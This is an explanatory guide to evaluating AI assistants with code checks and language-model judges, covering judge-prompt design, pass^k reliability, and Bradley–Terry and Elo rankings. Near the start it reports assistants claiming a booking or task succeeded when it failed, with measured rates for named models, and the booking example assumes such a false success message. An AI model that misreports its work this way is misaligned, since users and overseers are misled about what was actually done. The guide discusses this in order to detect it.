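The MCP-Atlas judge is not given the function calls, so this method is a poor fit for tasks where the model has to take an action. An assistant can write "Your table is booked" without having booked anything. Such false claims are common. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of the AutomationBench tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91% of those it failed.

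### Judging the whole record of calls

A judge can also read everything the model did. *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, which used this method for tasks involving more than 16,000 real web services. ChatGPT read the record of each attempt at least four times, and the majority verdict decided whether the model passed. ChatGPT also picked the better of two records, though *ToolLLM* acknowledges that human experts often disagreed about which was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few services, and others preferred a model that cross-checked many.

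ToolBench is now mainly of historical interest. *StableToolBench* (2024) reports that ToolBench's scoring gave a random result in some cases where the judge's verdict was uncertain, and an automatic pass if the judge rated a task unsolvable. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 55.6% of ToolBench's services are no longer available.

LiveMCPBench has 95 everyday tasks and a package of 70 servers with 527 tools. Many tasks involve news, prices or weather, so a fixed reference answer would soon be out of date. The judge receives the task, a list of key points the model must achieve, the full record of calls and the tool descriptions, then returns success or failure.

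A single verdict on a long record doesn't show what went wrong. In *LiveMCP-101* (2025), the judge scores the final result and the record separately. *MCP-Bench* (2025) uses code to check tool names and argument formats, and a judge to assess questions such as whether the model chose a suitable tool. The team already divides the work on its writing prompts in much the same way.

### One booking under each method

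Suppose a customer writes "Book the four of us into Trattoria Lucia at 7 pm". The reference call is:

```json
{"restaurant": "Trattoria Lucia", "party_size": 4, "time": "19:00"}
```

The team has added an optional `notes` argument to `book_table`. The booking program rejects any time that isn't in 24-hour form. The state check requires exactly one new booking, with the right restaurant, party size and time. The assistant ends with "Your table for four at Trattoria Lucia is booked for 7 pm." whatever happens.

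| What the assistant does | Structure match | State check | Judge reads final message | Judge reads full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the correct call | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the time as "7 pm", and the program rejects it | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Makes the correct call but adds the note "Dinner" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tries "7 pm", gets an error, then makes the correct call | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
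| Books a table for two, then another for four | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The last column assumes that the judge reads the record correctly and is asked whether the customer ended up with the right booking and no others.

The judge that reads only the final message passes all five, including the one where the customer has no table. Structure matching is too strict. It fails the call with the harmless note unless the team lists `notes` as an acceptable argument, and because it grades the first call, it fails the assistant that corrected its own mistake.

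Details of the set-up can change these verdicts. If the booking program converted "7 pm" to "19:00", the state check would pass that call. If the team compared the entire database with a reference copy, as τ-bench does, the note would cause a failure.

This team should use the state check to decide whether a booking passes. Structure matching is still useful for finding why a booking failed, and a judge can check that the message to the customer is true and polite.

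### Succeeding every time

An assistant that gets a booking right once may get it wrong on the next attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can test several solutions and keep one that works, but an assistant can't make several restaurant bookings and keep the best one.

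To estimate pass^k for one task, the team runs it n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If assistant A succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%.

| k | At least one success (pass@k) | All successes (pass^k) |
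|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

The measure can distinguish between assistants that have the same average success rate. For example, both assistants could succeed 50% of the time, with A always handling the same half of the prompts correctly and always failing the rest, while B has an even chance on every prompt. Pass^4 would be 50% for A but only about 6% for B (0.5⁴). A's failures are easier to manage because the company can find out which requests cause them and send those to staff.

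Real models fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Newer models are still inconsistent. In *E-Bench* (2026), which requires exact changes to a database, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% in all three.

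The formula matters when there are few runs. The estimate above is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead uses (c/n)^k, which is above zero if any run succeeds but tends to be too high. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that (c/n)^k in effect allows the same run to count more than once. For three successes in four runs, (c/n)^k gives a pass^4 of 32%, while the estimate above gives 0%. Anyone who publishes a pass^k score should therefore say which formula they used and how many runs they made.

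The team can run each of its 200 booking prompts four times with each assistant, starting from a fresh copy of the bookings each time. Code can apply the state check to all 1,600 runs. The average success rate estimates how often a customer's request will succeed, and pass^4 helps show whether the failures are spread across all requests or concentrated in a few.

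## Writing the question put to the judge

Code can check the paragraph and word limits in the nut-allergy prompt, and the team needs a judge for the other requirements. Its first attempt at a judge prompt might look like this:

```text
You are a strict judge. Rate this reply from a restaurant assistant
from 1 to 10.

{reply}
```

A program replaces `{reply}` with the text to grade. The judge will return a number even though the prompt doesn't include what the customer asked for or explain what makes a reply good. A fuller prompt can have six parts: the task, one or more responses, the criteria, a reference, an instruction about reasoning, and an output format.

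### The task and the response

A judge that sees only a response can't tell whether the response contradicts anything outside it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had three passages to work from and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

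A more capable judge didn't make up for the missing material. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims and asked whether a document supported each one. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

The team should therefore give the judge the whole request, along with any company policy that the assistant had to follow. Kumar and colleagues note that standard judge templates have no place for such a policy. But irrelevant material can increase false alarms. Their judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question. So the team should include the kitchen's allergy policy in the prompt but leave out the rest of the staff handbook.

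### The criteria

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* builds a judge for company mottos and uses a separate prompt for each criterion. The prompt for brand fit instructs the judge to ignore offensiveness, which another prompt covers, so "Lift big or be a loser" passes the brand-fit check for a gym that wanted an aggressive tone. If one prompt covered both criteria, the developers couldn't tell from a "fail" which problem the judge had found.

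*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several skills, requires each criterion to be clear, measurable and independent of the others, and to test only one thing. *PLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark, tells its judge to score only what the response states and not to fill in missing reasoning. The team needs a similar rule, or the judge might accept "get in touch" as a request to phone.

Criteria should also fit the task. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, criteria written for the individual question did better in controlled comparisons. One judge given a generic definition of correctness had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.08 with legal experts. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, stating the requirements didn't help the judge find more errors, but it reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer.

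Criteria guide a judge better than adjectives do. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that the word "strict" made some judges' grades drop sharply, while "rigorous" had a much smaller effect on the same judges. The Chrome guide, however, recommends giving the judge a "strict expert persona".

### Choosing a format

The team also has to specify in the prompt what kind of verdict it wants. The main options are below, and the team can add a reference to any of the first three.

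| Format | Judge returns | Useful for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | A score, or pass/fail, for one response | Measuring one assistant on its own | Scores bunch near the top |
| Pairwise comparison | The better response, or a tie | Small differences, such as in tone | The winner may still be bad |
| Rubric | Met or not met for each criterion | Finding which requirement failed | Misses faults that no criterion covers |
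| Grading against a reference | Whether the response agrees with it | Questions with one right answer | Fails good answers that differ from it |

Scores for single responses are the easiest to collect, but most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that scores changed between runs and clustered near the top of the scale.

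A longer scale may not help a judge distinguish more levels of quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4's scores out of ten separated only three levels of human-rated quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The project therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2. The best scale may also depend on the judge and the dataset. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

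The Chrome guide recommends pass/fail labels because they force a clear decision, but judges can still be too lenient when using them. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback.

Comparing two responses can reveal differences that separate scores miss. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o agreed with the human preference in 90.5% of pairs when it named the better response, and in 88.0% when it scored each one separately. Smaller judges often did better with separate scores, perhaps because considering two responses at once requires a more capable model.

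Some pairwise prompts ask for more than a winner. The prompt in *PopAlign* (2024) has the judge write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, and choose one of five labels, which range from one assistant being "significantly better" to the other being "significantly better". The team needs only "A", "B" or "tie" for its comparison of tone, but it should ask about each pair in both orders because the order can affect the verdict.

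### When a reference helps

Judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found this when testing judges in three languages for *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human grades generally supported the changes.

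*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured errors in both directions. The researchers used a database to calculate the answers to 755 questions about solar cells, then had judges grade 4,530 responses from six systems, with and without the answer key.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, with key | Without key | Correct answers rejected, with key | Without key |
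|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 45.7% | 16.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 58.0% | 7.3% | 22.4% |

Without the answer key, both Qwen judges ranked the worst system first, though only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated overall accuracy at 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%, because the wrong answers it accepted were partly offset by the correct answers it rejected. But it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database, so it estimated that system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. These questions are an extreme case, since many need statistics from large numbers of papers and no judge could be expected to know the answers.

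*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) removed the detailed criteria from the judges' prompts for 12 exam questions but kept the official answers where they existed. Agreement between judges hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.888 after, where 1 is perfect). Removing the official answers as well cut agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks.

A reference can also mislead the judge. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in news summaries, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when given the original article. Adding a good human-written summary as a reference raised that to 70%, probably because two good summaries can include different facts and the judge treated anything missing from the reference as an error. Adding a reference did improve the judge's accuracy on questions with one correct answer.

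Giving a judge a single official answer can make it too harsh. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a legal benchmark, the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers in a human-checked sample and wrongly passed only 0.9%. Some of the answers it failed were correct but less specific than the official one.

The team should give the judge the actual hours when grading a question about opening hours. For the nut-allergy prompt, it should include the requirements and the kitchen's policy but leave out the team's own sample reply.

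### Partial credit and requirements that must pass

A rubric can require a response to meet every criterion to pass, or it can give partial credit. All-or-nothing scores are not very informative when almost every response fails. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, four models earned full credit on between 1.0% and 3.8% of their attempts. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

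Partial credit can also hide a serious fault, so the benchmark marks some criteria as "blockers". A response that fails a blocker can't earn full credit.

The team already fails any reply that makes an unsafe promise about nuts. If it also reports partial scores, it should make the safety criterion a blocker, so that any reply that fails it scores zero.

### Turning the judge's output into a number

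The simplest way to get a score is to have the judge write it in a fixed format that a program can read. *GIM* gives its judges a schema, much like the schema for a function call, and retries failed requests up to three times. If there is still no readable verdict, the team should record the score as missing, because a zero would count against the assistant.

A written score leaves out how close the judge was to choosing another one. Language models write text in small units called tokens, and they give each possible next token a probability. If a judge is about to write a score from 1 to 5, a program can read the probabilities of the five digits and calculate a weighted average:

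average score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

The probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1. This method comes from G-Eval, a 2023 system that, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes, had GPT-4 grade text with explicit criteria and a form to fill in. Suppose a judge rates the tone of one reply from each of the team's assistants:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most probable score | Average score |
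|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's reply | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.30 |
| B's reply | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.45 |

The most probable score is 4 for both replies, so they tie. But A's average score is 0.85 higher, because the judge's next most probable score was 5 for A and 3 for B.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 cases, and the average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of them. Much of the gain seems to come from breaking ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the average was higher for the right response in 72% of those ties. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable scores tied in 35% of pairs, and the average was higher for the right response in 69% of them.

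In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues also found that averages usually work better, and they combined the full sets of probabilities from six small judges. A program learned how much weight to give each judge on each example. The learned weights clearly beat equal weights, but their advantage over the best single judge was uncertain in the original ten tests and became clearer only after the team added six more.

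These methods need the judge's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. The team could instead ask the same question several times with some randomness and average the answers, but this would cost more. It doesn't need averages for its yes/no criteria, where it wants a definite verdict.

### Whether the judge should reason first

The Chrome guide tells the judge to write its reasons before its verdict. A model generates text in order, so reasons written after the verdict can't affect it.

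Reasoning doesn't always improve the verdict. In Wang and colleagues' tests with average scores, judges did better without it in 30 of 40 cases. By the time a model has written out one line of reasoning, it tends to put nearly all the probability on a single score, so the average adds little. When GPT-4o scored responses separately, the effect was small:

| GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences | Reasoning first | No reasoning |
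|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Average score | 87.4% | 88.0% |

Reasoning mattered much more when small judges had to pick the better of two responses. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for grading, was right 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it.

Lin tested newer models and varied how much they reasoned. With the full rubric, this variation changed a judge's average score by at most 0.6% of full marks. The amount of reasoning mattered more when the judge had no official answer and had to work one out. The team's criteria need little working out, so a short quotation from the reply is probably enough. The team can also check the quotation when a verdict looks wrong.

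### Simple prompts against elaborate ones

Dev and colleagues at RAND compared five ways of grading with a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it.
- **List of items:** the judge marks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the marks.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights.
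- **Prompt optimisation:** software called DSPy repeatedly revises the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They tested these with five models on 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 long biology answers and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grades, adjusted for the length of each scale, so lower is better. A dash means the method wasn't part of that test.

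| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or close to best every time, while the elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. Optimisation may have fitted the prompts too closely to the artificial examples. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had exactly the same error with the optimised prompt, which suggests the prompt pushed them towards the same grades whatever the agent had done.

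RAND's main result is a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points. It compares the five models with weaker judges that also used a single rubric, so it mostly reflects the difference between models and is less evidence for simple prompts than it seems. The table is better evidence about the methods, though it includes no reasoning models.

Smaller models may need the question split into parts more than larger ones do. Marking the biology items separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

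Pairwise prompts show a similar pattern. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a short prompt with the longer ones from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.7% of the time when given the short prompt and between 81.1% and 83.0% when given the longer ones. The longer prompts did better on one dataset, MT-Bench. Across 25 open models, some other elaborate methods beat the short prompt on average, and weaker models tended to gain the most.

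### The team's second version

The team can fix its first prompt without making it much more complicated:

```text
Check a restaurant assistant's reply against the questions below.

Request: {request}
Kitchen policy: {policy}
Reply: {reply}

1. Does the reply say that the kitchen can cook for the guest?
2. Does it ask the guest to phone before the visit? Accept any wording
   that means phoning. "Contact us" is not enough.
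3. Is it free of safety promises that the kitchen policy doesn't support?
4. Is it polite enough to send to a guest?

Use only what the reply says. Ignore its length and layout.
For each question, quote the words that decide it, or write "none".
Then answer "yes" or "no".

Return only a JSON list with one entry per question, in this form:
{"question": 1, "quote": "...", "answer": "yes"}
```

| Change | What it fixes |
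|---|---|
| Adds the request and the kitchen policy | The judge can catch a reply that turns the guest away or promises too much |
| Replaces the score with four questions | The team can see which requirement failed |
| Defines what counts as phoning | "Call ahead" passes, and "contact us" fails |
| Tells the judge to ignore length and layout | The judge can't overrule the code that checks them |
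| Removes "strict" | The grades no longer depend on how a judge interprets that word |
| Asks for a quotation before each answer | The team can check the verdict against the reply |
| Fixes the output format | A program can read the answers |

The reply "No, sorry. Please phone before your visit." should now fail on the first question, even though it passes the code checks. Some evidence also supports asking for quotations. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of a source and made the judge cite one for each error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. If the judge keeps misreading a question, the team can add an example of a reply that passes and one that fails, as the Chrome guide recommends.

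Before grading all the replies, the team should try the prompt on a few whose correct verdicts it already knows. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its judges three such controls for each case: the official solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. Lin used blank exam papers, which scored zero in all 432 gradings, and official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. The team can use an empty reply and a good reply to a different customer, which should both fail, and an acceptable reply that it has written itself, which should pass.

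## Turning verdicts into scores and a ranking

For each written reply, the team now has four yes/no answers from the judge and the results of the code checks. It also has state checks on the bookings and verdicts on which assistant's message is better. To compare A with B, the team must reduce all this to a few numbers, and the choice of calculation can change which assistant ranks higher.

### Averages and pass rates

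The simplest calculation is an average. If 216 of A's 300 written replies meet every requirement, A's pass rate on the writing prompts is 72%. For scores on a scale, the team adds them up and divides by the number of replies.

The share of individual requirements met depends on how it is calculated, because prompts have different numbers of requirements. Suppose A meets both requirements of one prompt and four of the eight in another. Pooling the requirements gives 6 out of 10, or 60%, but averaging the two prompts' rates (100% and 50%) gives 75%. InFoBench pools the requirements, so prompts with more of them count for more.

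### Win rate

A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Suppose the judge compares models A and B on all 500 prompts. For prompts about a booking, it compares only the messages to the customer. If it prefers B on 270 prompts and A on 230, B's win rate is 270/500, or 54%.

Win rates don't measure how much a model wins by, so they can rank two models differently than average scores do. If B scored one point higher on those 270 prompts and A scored two points higher on the other 230, A's average would be 0.38 points higher even though B won more often.

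A judge's pairwise choices may also contradict its own scores. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had four judges score responses out of five and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted on 23% to 37% of pairs. Some of these conflicts come from ties on the coarse scale.

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, which is why AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models by their win rates against a fixed baseline. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length.

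### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength, θ, and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how often one candidate beats the other:

chance that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_B − θ_A))

Inverting the formula gives the difference in strength from the win rate. For the team's result, θ_B − θ_A = ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The conversion that Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use is typical:

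Elo rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

Since 400 / ln 10 is about 173.7, B's lead of 0.16 is worth about 28 Elo points. Only differences between ratings mean anything, and each difference corresponds to a predicted win rate:

| Elo gap | Predicted win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 28 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The same increase in win rate adds more points when a match-up is one-sided. Going from 54% to 55% adds 7 points, while going from 97% to 98% adds 72, although each takes five more wins out of 500. A model that won every comparison would have an infinite rating, so Kargi and Salinas add a small penalty for extreme strengths.

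The original Elo system doesn't fit all the results together. It updates both ratings after each match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In an Elo update, the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far each result can move a rating. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. Whichever wins the second comparison finishes ahead, with 1501.5 to the other's 1498.5, so the ranking depends on the order of the comparisons.

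Elo updates ratings after each comparison, which makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes, but not for a fixed set of responses. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that language models' ratings depended heavily on the order of the comparisons and on settings such as the update size, K. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model as well. Many published "Elo" ratings of language models are Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale.

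If a judge gives B a 28-point lead, people won't necessarily prefer B 54% of the time. Kargi and Salinas compared eight judges' ratings of 55 models with ratings based on human votes. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human votes did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their ratings differed from the human-based ones by 28 to 63 points on average. They tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low. Replacing each win or loss with a probability, based on how far apart the judge scored the two responses, cut the average error to 17.9 points.

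### Ties

Counting a tie as half a win keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can hide how often the judge saw a difference. In each row of this table, B's win rate is 54% with ties counted as half:

| B wins | Ties | A wins | Elo gap, ties as half | B's win rate without ties | Elo gap without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 0 | 230 | 28 | 54% | 28 |
| 170 | 200 | 130 | 28 | 57% | 47 |
| 70 | 400 | 30 | 28 | 70% | 147 |

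Some statistical models estimate the chance of a tie separately. *Polyrating* (2024) tested one of these, the Davidson model, on Chatbot Arena votes and found that it performed almost identically to Bradley–Terry with each tie counted as half a win for each side.

Dropping ties may work slightly better. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of human votes in which 30–40% of the comparisons were ties. Leaving ties out of the rating updates improved predictions of later results, ties included, by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. Ties were more common on very easy prompts, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference, so a tie may reflect the prompt more than the models.

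Ties can also come from an inconsistent judge. Kargi and Salinas record a tie when the judge changes its preference after the responses swap places. The team should report wins, ties and losses separately, along with the number of ties that came from such reversals.

### The choice of baseline

A baseline that is too strong wastes comparisons just as an outdated one does, because A and B will often both lose to it.

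*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tested each of 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard's 750 newer prompts. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.818 with the ranking from comparing every pair of models. A mid-strength baseline, Gemma 3 27B, raised that to 0.957. Across five judges, the choice of baseline affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did.

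The study recommends comparing every pair when there are three models or fewer. For a larger leaderboard, it suggests a mid-strength baseline and a trial run, since ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. With length control, comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results slightly raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, from 0.950 for the usual AlpacaEval ranking to 0.964.

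### Opponents and prompts

With only two candidates, a Bradley–Terry fit just restates the win rate. With three or more, each strength has to fit several win rates at once. Suppose the team adds an assistant C and runs 500 comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | Result | Winner's actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 270–230 | 54% | 49% |
| A against C | 340–160 | 68% | 63% |
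| B against C | 290–210 | 58% | 63% |

Fitting means finding the strengths that make these results most probable. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates models that play games against each other, does this with a method called minorization–maximization. It works with γ = e^θ, so that the chance of B beating A is γ_B / (γ_A + γ_B). Every γ can start at 1, and each round replaces it as follows:

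new γ_A = A's total wins / [500 / (γ_A + γ_B) + 500 / (γ_A + γ_C)]

A has 570 wins in total, B has 560 and C has 370, so the first round gives 1.14, 1.12 and 0.74. The program repeats this until the numbers stop changing. If C's rating is then set at 1000, A's is 1095 and B's is 1090.

A now ranks above B because it does particularly well against C, even though B beats A in 54% of their direct comparisons. Both rankings are valid, but the ratings describe performance against the whole pool. The team wants to choose between A and B, so it should use their direct comparison. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that uneven match-ups in Chatbot Arena's data made the Bradley–Terry model's predictions worse, especially for strong models with lopsided records.

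The mix of prompts matters in the same way. B's 270 wins might consist of 180 on the 300 writing prompts (60%) and 90 on the 200 booking prompts (45%). With 100 writing prompts and 400 booking prompts, the same rates would give B 240 wins, or 48%, and A would lead. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* gives every game equal total weight so that the most-played games don't dominate. Weighting writing and booking equally would give B 52.5%. The team chose prompts like those its customers send, so it has a good reason to keep the original weights.

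On public leaderboards, the mix of prompts can also influence what developers work on. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in the skill that the prompts tested most.

### Cycles

Sometimes no ranking fits all of a judge's verdicts. Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, answer the nut-allergy prompt. The judge might prefer A's reply to B's because it is warmer, B's to C's because it is clearer, and C's to A's because it is shorter. Each verdict is defensible, but together they form a cycle with no best reply.

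If whole assistants formed such a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A by 270 to 230 each time, each would win 500 of its 1,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same rating. With C as a fixed baseline, B would score 54% and A 46%, so B would rank above A even though A beat B directly.

Three studies from 2025 measured such contradictions. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested sets of three models on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no ranking of the three models fit the verdicts on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and this rate was highest when all three were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23%. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, the overall win rates between models contained no cycles, so the contradictions on single prompts mostly averaged out.

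Wang, Song and colleagues looked at sets of four or five responses and counted a set if it contained any contradiction. Larger sets have more chances to contain one:

| Judge | Sets of four with a contradiction | Sets of five with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Most of these contradictions involved ties. For example, the judge rated A and B equal, and B and C equal, but rated A better than C. Summing the judge's probabilities for each verdict over both orders, instead of recording a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts, cut GPT-4o's rates to 2.8% and 6.0%.

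Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 newer judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 30 verdicts per question, and they counted how many would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, the average was 1.1 when the answers came from models of very different ability and 4.1 when they all came from one model. At least 3.7 of those 4.1 changes came from verdicts that flipped when the two answers were swapped, so cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) were a small part of the problem.

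Writing one rubric per question and using it for every pair reduced the number of changes by 11%. The team's fixed list of questions should help in the same way. A ranking by average score can't contain a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

### A current system: AA-Briefcase v1.1

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* combines most of these calculations. It tests models on 91 office tasks from four multi-week projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The model works offline with the project's source files and produces documents such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Its work then goes through three kinds of check:

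- **Rubric:** a judge marks each criterion as passed or failed, without partial credit.
- **Analytical quality:** a judge compares the work with another model's and picks the one with the better analysis, or a tie.
- **Presentation:** a judge compares the same kind of pair for professional presentation.

Artificial Analysis uses two panels of three judges. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mark the rubrics, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash make the comparisons. A program assigns each verdict to one judge instead of having the panel vote, and balances the work across the panel. This costs about a third as much as asking all three. A judge that favours its own company's models can affect only about a third of the verdicts, but the other judges can't outvote it on those. The same judge marks a given rubric criterion for every model.

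Rubric results are pass rates, while comparisons produce wins and losses. To put both on one scale, Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into synthetic matches, in which code decides the winner. In the simplest version, a model that passed 14 of a task's 20 criteria would beat one that passed 12.

The ratings come from Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges' mistakes. If p is the chance that one piece of work beats another under the ordinary model, and q is the chance that a judge reports the result correctly, then:

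chance that the judge prefers it = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Artificial Analysis estimates q, the probability that a judge's verdict is correct, from past judgments, separately for analytical quality and presentation. For the rubric matches, q is 1 because code decides them without such errors. If q were 0.9 in the team's comparison, B's observed win rate of 54% would imply a true rate of 55%, and its lead would grow from 28 to 35 rating points. The change to Crowd-BT in version 1.1 changed the ratings but left the ranking mostly the same.

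Crowd-BT may not be the right correction for judge models. It widens the gaps between ratings, and Kargi and Salinas found that judges' gaps were already too wide compared with those from human votes, though on different tasks. Xu, Tan and colleagues argue in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) that Crowd-BT suits human workers who answer at random or dishonestly. Language models rarely do that, but they differ in how well they detect small differences in quality.

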